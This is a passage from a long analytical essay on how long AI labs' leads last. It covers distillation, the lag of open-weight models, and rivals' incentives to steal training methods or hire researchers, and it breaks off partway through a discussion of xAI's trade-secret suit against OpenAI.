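Distillation lets a rival pick up some of a leading model's abilities from its answers, without learning the leader's methods at all. So a lab can lose much of the commercial value of a multiplier even if nobody ever leaks it. (Strictly, the term means training on the full set of probabilities that the stronger model gives to each possible next token, which a customer normally can't see.)

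The best public measurements come from DeepSeek, which distilled R1 into smaller versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5. The table gives the distilled models' scores on two sets of competition mathematics problems (AIME and MATH) and on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
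| Distilled, largest | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled, smallest | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest model keeps most of R1's score on MATH but loses most of it on AIME. On GPQA it scores little better than the 25% expected from guessing. Epoch AI estimates the saving in pre-training compute at several-fold on GPQA and a hundredfold or more on MATH. These estimates differ so much that neither is a good guide to general ability.

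Evidence on broader ability suggests smaller gains from distillation. The open model Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was only one part of its training, so 6x is an upper limit on distillation's contribution. OpenAI's small GPT-5-mini probably has several times fewer parameters than GPT-5, and people comparing their answers preferred GPT-5 only 56% of the time. Such small models do much worse on other tests, especially of factual knowledge. Ho guesses, with low confidence, that distillation narrows a tenfold gap in compute by several times but doesn't close it.

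Distillation also needs little data. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples of roughly 5,000 tokens each, or 4 billion tokens. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling its Claude models, and alleges that MiniMax alone had at least 10 million exchanges with Claude. At 10,000 tokens per exchange, that is 100 billion tokens. Even if all of them were output tokens, they would cost only $2 million at the late-2026 price of Opus 5.5, compared with the billions Anthropic spends on R&D compute.

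A lab that copies a leader's model through distillation usually still needs reinforcement learning to get strong reasoning across many kinds of task, and it has to build the practice environments and pay for that training itself. Distilled models may also do better on well-known benchmarks than in ordinary use. A leader can protect its lead by refusing to sell its best model, or by selling it only to selected customers, but it gives up revenue by doing so.

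On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, September 2026). In talks in July, Chinese officials had reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique (Reuters, *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, November 2026). It is standard, and American labs use it to make their own small models. The Americans object to companies distilling somebody else's model without permission.

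OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms of service restrict customers from using distillation to build competing models. Distillation isn't illegal in itself, so a lab's most direct remedy is to close the accounts of customers who break the terms. This can cost the lab substantial revenue. Anthropic estimates that customers who violated its usage policy or commercial terms, by distillation or otherwise, contributed 5–7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. That comes to $1.7–2.3 billion.

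It is unclear how much distillation has helped the Chinese labs. An unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason they have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Researchers have also compared models' characteristic words and phrases to infer which models were trained on others' outputs. The patterns could mean that DeepSeek switched from training on OpenAI's outputs to training on those of Google's Gemini. But Ho has also heard suggestions that Anthropic trained on DeepSeek's outputs, and he isn't sure how much weight such evidence deserves.

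### How far behind are open-weight models?

Open-weight models show how long leads last against rivals that use all of these routes at once. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) counts the days between when a closed model first reaches a given score and when an open one matches it. On 3 December 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was 177.

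Other measures mostly give longer lags. Dborin (2026), in *Prediction*, found an average lag of just under five months across 18 benchmarks. Mozilla used METR's data on the length of tasks that models can complete half the time. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) covers only cybersecurity.

| Measure | Date | Lag of the best open models |
|---|---|---|
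| Benchmark scores (Raschka) | December 2026 | 93 days |
| Average of 18 benchmarks (Dborin) | June 2026 | just under 5 months |
| Epoch AI's capability index, average gap (Mozilla) | September 2026 | about 4 months |
| Length of tasks (Mozilla) | September 2026 | 4.4 months |
| Cybersecurity (Epoch AI) | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

These lags reflect compute and distillation as well as training methods. If frontier compute grows 5x a year and methods improve 3x a year, effective compute grows 15x a year, or about 2x in 93 days. Kimi K3.1 Pro would then have about half the frontier's effective compute. The true gap is probably larger, because the calculation uses release dates and the leading labs often have better models they haven't released.

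A lead of a few months matters commercially only for customers who need what the newest models can do. Mozilla estimates that the length of task closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months. At that rate, a 4.4-month lead means handling tasks about 1.74 times as long (2^(4.4/5.5)). The best closed models can handle tasks that take a person eight to twelve hours. Mozilla considers both open and closed models adequate for tasks shorter than eight hours.

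Some analysts therefore expect models to become a commodity. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that the Chinese models Kimi K3 and GLM 5.3 can do many of the coding tasks on which Anthropic built its business. They describe a widespread fear that open models will stay good enough at a fraction of the cost, which would be disastrous for frontier labs' margins. So far the effect has been milder. Anthropic's revenue was running at $65 billion a year by Sacra's estimate when Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, and at $80 billion by the end of October.

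### Does a lead compound or fade?

A lead could reinforce itself, because a better model brings in revenue and investment, which buy compute for the larger runs and additional experiments that produce the next better model. But rivals close part of any gap by copying the leader and distilling its models, and they have more to learn when the leader is further ahead.

Whether the lead grows depends on which of the two is stronger. Let L be the lead in months, and suppose that in each month rivals close a fraction f of it, the leader's extra money adds a fraction r, and the leader's existing advantages in compute and staff add a fixed amount d. The lead then changes by

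d + (r − f) · L

each month. If f is larger than r, the lead settles at d/(f − r). With d = 0.3, f = 10% and r = 4%, it settles at five months, however long it was to begin with. If r rises to 12% and nothing else changes, there is no level at which the lead settles, and it grows from five months to about ten within a year. (These values are also invented.)

The record for open models looks like the case in which the lead settles. Dborin's average lag was almost flat over the period he studied. On one index the lag seemed to be shrinking, with a trend line that reached zero around 3 December 2026, but he doubted that result. Raschka measured a lag of 93 days on that day. Mozilla also observes that the gap reopens with every round of releases.

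Ho thinks the gap in capability has stayed roughly constant because the gap in compute has. If he is right, a larger American lead in compute would widen the capability gap. That lead may grow as new American data centres open and US export controls keep the best chips from Chinese companies. Tang Jie, the chief executive of Z.ai, has said that the gap between American and Chinese AI may already be widening. Regulation could narrow it. According to *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026), Anthropic warns investors that stricter rules in the West could let competitors elsewhere innovate and scale faster.

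Advantages among the top labs show little sign of compounding. Anthropic had record revenue in the third quarter of 2026 but still lost ground to OpenAI, whose compute budget is at least as large as Anthropic's and whose researchers know many of the same methods. Axios remarks that the winner on any measure of the AI race changes constantly.

AI-run research could change this, and Anthropic's business plan depends on it. Rijo reports that in the November amendment, the company told investors it might "imminently" meet its own definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". If such research lets the leader progress twice as fast as its rivals for six months, it adds six months to the lead at the rivals' pace, which is more than most estimates of the whole lag behind the frontier today. This requires the leader's agents to be better than the ones its rivals can build or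 rent. If every lab has agents of about the same quality, g rises for all of them and the lead from a given multiplier gets shorter. When g goes from 3 to 9, a private 2x multiplier lasts 3.8 months instead of 7.6.

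## The incentive to steal training methods

Rivals can legally shorten a lab's lead by reading papers, repeating the research or hiring the lab's staff. They can also steal its methods. The argument that many will try has four premises:

1. A training method can be worth hundreds of millions of dollars.
2. It can be small enough for one person to remember.
3. A thief avoids the cost of the search that found it.
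4. The thief will probably escape detection, and the punishment is small compared with the gain.

Each premise is true of some thieves and some methods. Few combinations of thief and method satisfy all four.

### What a stolen method is worth to the thief

A year's use of a 1.2x multiplier is worth about $912 million to a lab that spends $5 billion on R&D compute. But a thief applies the method to its own compute, and it gains only the time until it would have had the method anyway, from its own research or somebody else's paper. Its gain is roughly

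S · ln m · T + R − W − P

where S is the thief's yearly spending on compute, m the multiplier at the thief's scale and T the head start in years. R is the cost of the search that the thief no longer has to do, W the cost of taking the method and making it work, and P the expected penalty.

The table gives only the first term, S · ln m · T. The large rival spends as much on R&D compute as OpenAI did in 2024, and the small one spends about as much as Z.ai. The head starts are invented.

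| Thief | Yearly compute spending | Head start | Gain from a 1.2x method | Gain from a 2x method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large rival | $5 billion | 3 months | $228 million | $866 million |
| Small rival | $200 million | 12 months | $36 million | $139 million |
| Small rival, further behind | $200 million | 24 months | $73 million | $277 million |

The large rival gains most in absolute terms, even though it would soon have found the method itself. The small rival would have to be more than six years from finding it to gain as much. But the small rival gains more relative to its budget. If it is a year behind, the 1.2x method is worth 18% of its yearly compute spending, compared with under 5% for the large rival.

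The small rival gains less if the method's benefit grows with the size of the run, and more if the rival can't get enough chips. If export controls keep the rival from buying chips that would earn three times their price, the 1.2x method is worth about $109 million to it instead of $36 million.

A small lab can't overtake a large one by stealing its training methods, because the large lab still has them. Epoch AI points out that a tenfold gap in compute remains tenfold if both labs benefit equally from the same method.

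### Simple ideas and know-how

At the Council on Foreign Relations in March 2025, Amodei spoke of $100 million secrets that are a few lines of code. He was sure that people were trying to steal them and thought they might be succeeding, but gave no evidence. He mentioned China's record of large-scale industrial espionage and asked the US government for more help in defending companies like his. This help was one of three security proposals Anthropic had made to the White House, along with export controls on chips and government testing of models for national-security risks.

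On the podcast Cheeky Pint five months later, Stripe co-founder John Collison asked him about the remark. Amodei replied that some secrets are like that, but that know-how and the ability to build complex systems matter more as the field matures. Other labs tend to discover simple ideas independently, such as a small change to the transformer, or hear about them before long. An engineering system that is hard to build depends on many people's knowledge, so it is harder to leak and, in his view, much easier to defend.

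The two remarks are compatible. A complex system is harder for a thief to reproduce than a simple idea, but it gives a longer head start. Even a short head start can be valuable to a large rival, for which getting a 1.2x method one month early is worth $76 million. For a rival that spends $200 million, the same month is worth $3 million, which could easily be less than the cost of testing the method.

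The most attractive target is an idea that is simple to state but expensive to find. The Chinchilla rule fits in one sentence, but finding it took many expensive training runs. Buck Shlegeris reports that people at OpenAI and Anthropic knew the rule before it was published. If he is right, they could have discovered it independently or learned it from a leak, and outsiders usually can't tell which.

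### RAND's definition and six properties

In their RAND study, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define an algorithmic insight as a novel technique, method or piece of design know-how that materially improves an AI system, for example by making it more efficient or easier to deploy. The definition includes both the concept and its practical implementation, but excludes model weights, raw data and general knowledge that is already public.

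They list six properties of an insight. The first four affect how hard the insight is to protect, and the last two affect how much a thief would want it. The right-hand column relates each property to the formula above.

| Property | What it describes | Effect on the thief's gain |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity and size | A few sentences, or tens of thousands of lines of code | Small insights lower W |
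| Access | How many employees need it for their work | Wide access lowers W |
| Medium and location | Code, documents or people's memories | Copying files leaves more evidence than remembering, which raises P |
| Observability | Whether outsiders can infer it from the product | Rivals can legally copy what they can observe, which lowers T |
| Transferability | Whether it works on other models and hardware | Poor transfer lowers m |
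| Shelf life | How long before rivals find it or something replaces it | A long shelf life raises T |

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues see no strong connection between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to protect. The idea behind the transformer, for example, is simple enough to leak in a casual conversation.

The study draws on 20 experts at a May 2025 workshop. Most were security specialists and only one was listed as an expert in AI research, so their judgement of how secrets leak deserves more weight than any views they had on what a training method is worth. They considered people a greater risk than computers, and worried especially about employees who reveal something by accident. A rival can benefit from an accidental leak without planning a theft, at almost no expense and possibly without penalty.

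### What the thief saves

Stealing a method can save a lab far more in research spending than having the method early is worth. Finding a 1.2x multiplier cost OpenAI perhaps $360 million to $750 million on average in 2024. If a large rival would otherwise have spent as much to find the same method, the saved search cost, R, alone exceeds the $228 million in the table. A small rival saves much less, because it could not have afforded that search and would have waited for someone to publish the method.

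The thief still has to make the method work in its own training code. In the earlier example of a lab that tries 100 ideas, testing one idea at both small and large scale cost $3.2 million. At that price, a method that improves efficiency by only 1% isn't worth stealing for the small rival, which would gain $2 million from a year's head start. It would be worth stealing for the large rival, which would gain $12 million from a three-month head start.

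Knowledge of what failed can also be worth stealing. In the same example, 87% of the money went to the 98 ideas that didn't work. A rival can't infer those failures from a released model, so they remain secret longer than many successes. The RAND workshop's notes also treat knowing what doesn't work as part of an insight.

Stolen weights save a thief much more work than a stolen method does. The thief can run the model at once and adapt it without doing any research. A stolen method produces nothing until the thief trains a model with it, but it can then improve every later model too. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Someone who stole it before publication would have had no product, but could have made every language model they trained afterwards more useful.

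A thief with little compute should prefer to steal a model's weights, while one that trains its own large models has more use for training methods. A thief who steals the weights can also infer some of the methods used to train the model.

### What the criminal cases show

In the best-documented case, Google software engineer Linwei Ding uploaded more than two thousand pages of confidential documents to his personal cloud account between May 2022 and April 2023, according to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. During that time he discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese company and began founding another. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

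In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. An FBI official called it the first conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges. On 20 August a judge overturned part of the verdict, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reports that the judge acquitted Ding of espionage but upheld the theft conviction. The judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" and found too little evidence that Ding had intentionally colluded with the Chinese government.

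The jury found that Ding had stolen documents about Google's AI chips, its network cards, and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as one supercomputer, but not that he had taken a training method. Such software can lower the dollar cost of training but not the FLOP required, and two thousand pages about it would be too much for anyone to memorise. The case fits Amodei's later view that the valuable secrets are increasingly complex systems, but it also shows that one employee can copy the documentation of such a system.

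Authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer on 9 October 2026, accusing them of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed model weights, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested* (October 2026). Ifeng reported in November that the engineer had pleaded not guilty. Nobody has shown that a training method was taken, but OpenAI's statement about weights doesn't rule it out, because a device in that room could have recorded people discussing one.

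Neither case therefore supports the claim that thieves are taking training methods worth $100 million, but the two cases are also weak evidence against it. Prosecutors can prove that someone copied files more easily than that someone remembered an idea, so thefts of remembered ideas, which best fit the argument, are the least likely to reach a court. The cases also don't show how many other thefts went unnoticed.

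### Is the penalty large enough?

How much the risk of punishment deters theft depends on who bears it. Trade-secret theft carries up to ten years in prison per count, a serious deterrent for an employee who would get only a small part of the method's value. Ding is appealing, and in October 2026 the State Department sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* (Hess, 2026) puts the number of sanctioned entities at five.

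A large American lab has much more to lose. Suppose it has a 5% chance of getting caught stealing a method worth $228 million to it. The theft pays only if getting caught would cost less than about $4.6 billion. Losing corporate customers or having to retrain its models could cost the lab more than that. Rivals can also sue, as xAI sued OpenAI over trade secrets. A small foreign company with few American customers has less to fear, but it also has less compute on which to use the method.

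Punishment also comes late. Prosecutors charged Ding in March 2024, eleven months after his last upload to the cloud account. By then, many training methods would no longer have been exclusive. A conviction can't restore the victim's lead, though it may deter other thieves.

### Why a state might pay more

A company that steals a method will keep it from its domestic competitors, but a state can give it to all of its labs, so for a state S is the labs' combined spending. If the labs spend $10 billion a year on compute and would otherwise take a year to find a 1.2x method, stealing it is worth about $1.8 billion.

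This is a lot compared with the cost of espionage. RAND's framework assumes a budget of up to $10 million for an ordinary operation by a leading state agency, which can carry out more than 100 of them a year. Even with a one-in-ten chance of success, a $10 million operation breaks even if the gain is $100 million. The framework assumes a budget of up to $1 billion for a state's highest-priority operations. Spending $1 billion to steal the method worth $1.8 billion makes sense if the chance of success is above 55%.

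States also want things that S · ln m · T leaves out, such as military power. They already have intelligence services, whose officers are seldom tried in American courts. But an agency has to recognise which methods matter and quickly get them to engineers who can use them, because a method that arrives six months late may have lost most of its value.

Leopold Aschenbrenner's Situational Awareness made the strongest case that a state would want to steal training methods. He expected that within a few years algorithmic secrets would matter more than a cluster 10x or 100x larger. Because labs had stopped publishing their advances, he expected their methods to diverge and American labs to be years ahead if they could keep their secrets. He also thought American labs were developing the methods that would replace training on ever more internet text, and that China would be stuck without those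 methods.

He compared this with export controls, which he guessed raised the cost of compute for Chinese labs about threefold. He estimated that efficiency improves about 3.2x a year, so leaking one year's methods would cancel the effect of the controls. He called it inconsistent to accept costs of hundreds of billions of dollars for the controls while leaving the methods poorly protected.

At that rate, a 10x advantage in methods would be a two-year lead, and 100x would be four years. Measured leads are much shorter. The best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, were three to seven months behind on the measures from late 2026. If methods explained the whole lag, the multiplier would be only 1.3x to 2x. The MIT study also suggests that the advantage from methods is small, since it attributes most of the progress at the frontier to compute, although its compute figures are doubtful.

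Aschenbrenner could reply that the lag is short because the secrets leaked. He predicted in 2024 that key breakthroughs would reach the Chinese government within 12 to 24 months, and he quotes the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who assumed that China was already downloading all American AI research every night. But publication, independent discovery and distillation would also shorten the lag, and no public evidence separates their effects from those of theft. The claim of a 10x advantage is therefore unproven. But even a 2x advantage, which would be worth $6.9 billion a year in the example of labs that spend $10 billion, gives a state plenty of reason to steal.

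### What secrecy costs research

A lab can make theft harder, but many of the measures also slow its own researchers. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe five levels of security for insights, each meant to stop a more capable thief than the last:

| Level | Thief it should stop | Thief's budget | Cost to research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur | Up to $1,000 | Minimal |
| 2 | A professional looking for easy targets | Up to $10,000 | Minimal. Teams share sensitive work only with those who need it |
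| 3 | Criminal groups, industrial spies and insiders | Up to $1 million | Noticeable. Formal barriers between projects, and no personal devices for research |
| 4 | An ordinary operation by a leading state | Up to $10 million | High. Limits on travel, remote work and publication, and no AI coding assistants hosted elsewhere |
| 5 | A leading state's top-priority operation | Up to $1 billion | Very high. Vetted staff, no remote work on protected insights, and living quarters on site |

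(Insiders usually have much less money than the table suggests, but they already have access.)

Protecting weights interferes less with daily work than protecting methods does, because a lab can keep weights on a few servers, while researchers have to discuss methods to improve them. At level 5, nobody may work on more than one of the most sensitive projects, although AI researchers often need to combine ideas from several. The experts largely agreed on levels 1 and 2. Above those, they disagreed more about whether the protection was worth it than about how much it would cost.

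The RAND study doesn't estimate how much each level would slow research. Aschenbrenner discusses a slowdown of 10%. If a lab's efficiency would otherwise rise 3x a year, that slowdown would reduce the rise to about 2.7x. For a lab that spends $5 billion on R&D compute, having the lost efficiency for a year would be worth about $550 million.

The lab also loses 1.2 months of progress to the slowdown every year. If its rivals don't accept the same restrictions, a lead of 2.5 months disappears in about two years. Strict security therefore benefits a single lab only if theft would otherwise let rivals gain more than 1.2 months on it each year.

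Aschenbrenner calls this a tragedy of the commons. Each lab fears falling behind its American competitors, but the country would be better off if they all slowed down together. He argues that a national advantage of 90% of the original pace is better than the zero advantage left if rivals steal everything. That comparison assumes that thieves now take everything at once and that security would stop them completely. Suppose instead that half of American progress leaks, and that strict security reduces the leak to 40%. The advantage then rises only from 50% to 54% of the original pace (60% of 90%).

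Some secrecy requires giving up much less than 10%. Aschenbrenner thinks that thousands of people have access to the labs' most important secrets, but that perhaps only dozens at a lab need the key details of any one breakthrough. Trading firms manage to protect their ideas, even though people in the industry told him that an hour's conversation could give away a firm's whole advantage. Amodei said on Cheeky Pint that Anthropic tells employees only what they need to know about its secrets but is very open about everything else.

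Trading firms mostly protect their secrets from competitors, but a state can spend far more than a competitor to steal a secret. Secure buildings and staff vetting can take years to arrange, so a lab that wants protection against states would have to start paying for them before it knew which methods it would need to protect.

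## Why labs pay so much for researchers

A company that wants a rival's methods can often hire the people who know them. Hiring is legal, and the new employee also brings skill and future ideas. In 2025 Meta reportedly offered some AI researchers packages of $100 million or more. That is hundreds of times an ordinary research salary but a small part of what a frontier lab spends on compute.

### The gain that would justify $100 million

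If a lab spends $5 billion a year on R&D compute, a researcher on a $100 million package would cover their cost by making the lab's work 2% more efficient for one year (S ln m, with S = $5 billion and m = 1.02).

That is the best case. The hire may find nothing, colleagues may have been about to find the same thing, and rivals may soon have it too. Let B be the pay package, p the chance that the hire produces an improvement, and T the time in years until colleagues or rivals would have had it. The package breaks even when

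p · S · ln m · T = B, or m = e^(B/(pST))

For B = $100 million and S = $5 billion, the required multiplier rises quickly:

| Chance of success | Head start | Multiplier needed |
|---|---|---|
| Certain | 1 year | 1.02x |
| 1 in 2 | 1 year | 1.04x |
| 1 in 2 | 6 months | 1.08x |
| 1 in 2 | 3 months | 1.17x |
| 1 in 10 | 3 months | 2.2x |

Such offers are rational only for the largest labs. A lab that spends $200 million on compute would need a 1.65x compute multiplier to justify one even if success were certain and the head start lasted a full year, and a 55x multiplier on the assumptions in the fourth row.

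The biggest reported packages cover several years. A package of $250 million over four years costs the lab $62.5 million a year. If the researcher has a 50% chance of success each year and each success gives the lab a three-month head start, the lab breaks even when each success yields a compute multiplier of 1.11x. That is less than the 1.2x that Amodei calls small.

But this calculation overstates the hire's value, because researchers need compute to find efficiency gains, and a cheaper colleague would have found some with the same chips. If the star finds a 1.2x gain where the colleague would have found 1.15x, the star adds only about 4%. That is worth $213 million to the lab over a year, or $53 million over three months.

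### What labs have reportedly paid

Google's deal with the chatbot company Character.AI in August 2024 set the precedent. Google paid about $2.7 billion, according to The Wall Street Journal, to license the company's technology and bring back Noam Shazeer, a co-inventor of the transformer, along with some of his colleagues. Much of the money went to Character.AI's other shareholders, so the total is not what Google paid for Shazeer alone.

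Meta began a hiring spree in mid-2025 to staff a new "superintelligence" lab. The pay figures come from press reports, mostly based on anonymous sources. The Decoder (2025) cites Wired on the largest offers, at least ten of which reportedly went to OpenAI employees. Fortune (2025) cites Bloomberg's figure for Ruoming Pang, a former Apple executive. Axios' *These AI experts are getting offered boatloads of cash by Zuckerberg* (2025) cites The New York Times' figure for Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher.

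Meta spokesman Andy Stone called reports of packages worth up to $300 million false, according to *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay*. He also denied that anyone had received a $100 million signing bonus, according to *AI 人才的天价年薪，定价权握在买方账本手里* by the Chinese commentator 宁明亮Seerning (2026). But OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman spoke publicly of $100 million offers to his staff, and Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann confirmed the offers were real and called them cheap for the value created. Meta was recruiting from both men's companies. Total packages of around $100 million are therefore plausible, but the details are not reliable.

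Evidence on ordinary pay is better and shows how unusual these packages are. Epoch AI finds that OpenAI and Anthropic pay junior researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek does, even after adjusting for purchasing power. For China, 虎嗅's *大厂疯抢AI人* (2026) cites average pay from the careers platform Maimai, and ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026) gives recent top pay. *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay* relays The Wall Street Journal's report on what OpenAI paid to keep its staff.

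| Recipient | Date | Reported pay |
|---|---|---|
| Largest Meta offers | July 2025 | Up to $300 million over four years |
| Matt Deitke, Meta | August 2025 | $250 million over four years |
| Ruoming Pang, Meta | July 2025 | $200 million over several years |
| Guo Daya, ByteDance | April 2026 | About 100 million yuan ($14 million) |
| Elite specialists, China | November 2026 | Up to 20 million yuan ($2.8 million) a year |
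| OpenAI staff, retention bonus | Start of 2026 | Up to $1.5 million |
| Research scientists, Meta | July 2025 | Median about $400,000 a year |
| Junior researchers, OpenAI and Anthropic | April 2026 | About $350,000 a year |
| AI scientists and team leads, China | January to April 2026 | Average 1.6 million yuan ($220,000) a year |
| Junior researchers, DeepSeek | April 2026 | $100,000 to $200,000 a year |

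Accounts of the Chinese AI job market in 2026 conflict. 华尔街见闻's *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂* describes pay rising at every level, with doctoral interns earning 5,000 yuan a day or more. But Wei Xiaokang, who used to run recruiting at ByteDance and Meituan, says the market changed in 2026. In 凤凰网's *前字节、美团招聘负责人：给顶尖大模型人才开1亿元年薪“不贵”* (2026), he describes graduates with papers at top conferences and internships at leading labs who can't get interviews, because only a few companies still compete to build large models. He still thinks 100 million yuan a year is not expensive for the very best people when training costs tens of billions. That salary would be 0.5% of a 20 billion yuan training budget.

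### What did Meta get?

Meta's models improved greatly after the hiring spree. By September 2026, its Muse Spark 1.3 ranked third on Artificial Analysis' index, behind two Claude models, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 Scores 62 on Intelligence Index, Sits Third Overall* (2026). The ranked version was available only to selected partners.

Its small models also became competitive on price. Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026) reports that Muse Ember matched Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 in November at $0.14 per task, about a third of Haiku's $0.41. But Muse Ember had less factual knowledge, and Meta's stronger Muse Wonder cost $6.95 per task. These are prices to customers, so they don't measure how efficiently Meta trains or runs its models.

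The best evidence on efficiency is Meta's reported gain of more than 10x from Llama 4 Maverick to the first Muse Spark. For a lab that spends $5 billion a year on R&D compute, getting a 10x gain three months earlier is worth about $2.9 billion, enough for eleven pay packages of $250 million. But Meta started from behind and may mostly have adopted what its rivals already knew, and nobody can tell how far Meta would have got with well-paid but ordinary researchers.

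The money also didn't stop people from leaving. 宁明亮Seerning cites data from People in AI showing that Meta hired 778 research scientists in a year and lost 785. In the same data, the median tenure of Anthropic's researchers was 0.8 years, but hiring alone would put the median below one year even if nobody had left. Anthropic's research staff grew by about 150%, so at least 60% of them must have joined within the year.

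### What a lab is buying

Labs pay researchers for their future ideas and for their judgement about which experiments to run. In 2024, OpenAI spent about $4.5 billion on R&D compute outside its final training runs. A researcher whose judgement kept 2.2% of that spending from being wasted would have saved about $100 million without inventing anything.

Labs also pay for tacit skill, practical know-how that is hard to write down, such as recognising early that a large training run is going wrong. Few people get the chance to acquire it. A headhunter quoted in an article on 华尔街见闻 says only about 200 people in China can lead large-scale pre-training.

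A researcher's tacit skill is hard to separate from knowledge of their former employer's methods. 华尔街见闻 describes Chinese companies as buying "recipes", meaning the model size, the data mix, the training order and the tricks that make it work. Zhou Chang, who had led multimodal pre-training at Alibaba, joined ByteDance in 2024 for at least ten million yuan a year and reportedly helped it make rapid progress on models that handle images and video. He may have brought Alibaba's recipe, including its record of failures, or he may have been skilled enough to develop a new one.

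A lab may also pay to keep a researcher away from a rival. 宁明亮Seerning argues that this defensive motive explains the highest pay, because labs bid according to what they would lose if a competitor hired the person. Suppose a researcher would add $60 million to a lab's profit, but working for a rival would cost the lab $40 million in lost sales. The lab should then bid up to $100 million, the sum of the two.

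Pay data can only partly separate these motives. Knowledge of a rival's methods goes stale within months, so a lab paying mainly for that knowledge would pay early and offer the most to people straight from a leading competitor. Deitke came from the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit that publishes much of its work, and Pang came from Apple, which was not a leader in language models. Meta is therefore very unlikely to have paid either of them mainly for a frontier lab's secrets. Chinese companies also pay new graduates several million yuan a year, though some of these graduates have interned at other labs.

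The timing of payments is less informative. Deitke could reportedly get up to 40% of his package in the first year, compared with 25% if Meta spread it evenly. Paying early would make sense if Meta were buying knowledge that will soon be out of date, but companies also do it to replace shares that new employees give up when they leave their old employer. The offers to OpenAI staff fit every explanation, since those researchers had skill, ideas and secrets, and losing them would hurt OpenAI.

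Pay is only an indirect measure of a researcher's value. The lab that wins a bidding contest needs to pay only slightly more than the runner-up would, so the researcher may be worth far more than the package. But the lab that most overestimates a researcher is also the most likely to win, so the package may instead be more than the researcher is worth.

### Where hiring ends and misappropriation begins

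In US federal law, information is a trade secret if its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret and it has economic value because others don't know it and can't readily work it out. An unpublished training recipe can qualify, but a researcher's general skill and anything in a published paper do not. Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act, a company misappropriates a trade secret if it acquires, discloses or uses it when it knows, or should know, that it was obtained by improper means or in breach of a duty of confidentiality.

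California, where OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have their headquarters, makes it hard to stop an employee from joining a competitor. State law voids almost all non-compete clauses, the contract terms that forbid such moves. Some other states let an employer argue that a former employee will inevitably use the employer's secrets in a similar new job. California rejects this "inevitable disclosure" argument because accepting it would have the same effect as a non-compete clause, as the law firm Beck Reed Riden explains in *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*.

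In Britain and some other places, employers can keep departing staff on paid leave before they join a rival. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind did this with some British staff for up to a year. Two months of leave for someone on $400,000 a year costs $67,000, while keeping a 1.2x method private for those two months is worth about $150 million to a lab that spends $5 billion a year on R&D compute. A year's leave would outlast the lead from a 2x method if efficiency rises 3x a year.

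### xAI's suit against OpenAI

Xuechen Li was a senior engineer who worked on post-training for xAI's model Grok 4. In August 2025 xAI sued him, alleging that he took confidential files and planned to bring them to OpenAI. He sold about $7 million of his xAI shares three days before he quit, according to the complaint, as reported in Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025).

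The following month, the US District Court for the Northern District of California barred Li from generative-AI work at OpenAI or any other competitor until xAI confirmed that he no longer had its confidential information (*Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Temporary Restraining Order*, 2025). OpenAI withdrew its job offer.

xAI then sued OpenAI as well, pointing to eight employees who had left for OpenAI at around the same time. Judge Rita Lin dismissed that suit in February 2026 because it did not "point to any misconduct by OpenAI", as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026) reports. xAI tried again with a complaint that focused on a presentation Li had given while OpenAI was recruiting him. On 15 June 2026 Lin dismissed the case for good.

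Her *Order Granting Motion to Dismiss Without Leave to Amend* rejects xAI's claim at several points:

- **Inducement.** OpenAI had asked Li to present a past project. Lin called such requests a routine part of hiring and found no sign that OpenAI had asked for anything secret. Otherwise, any employer that asked about a candidate's past work could face a lawsuit.
- **Knowledge.** xAI had not shown how much detail Li gave, or that OpenAI's engineers should have recognised it as a trade secret. The first slide was marked "confidential", but xAI didn't allege that he had displayed it, and the word could have referred to his agreement to keep OpenAI's recruitment process private.
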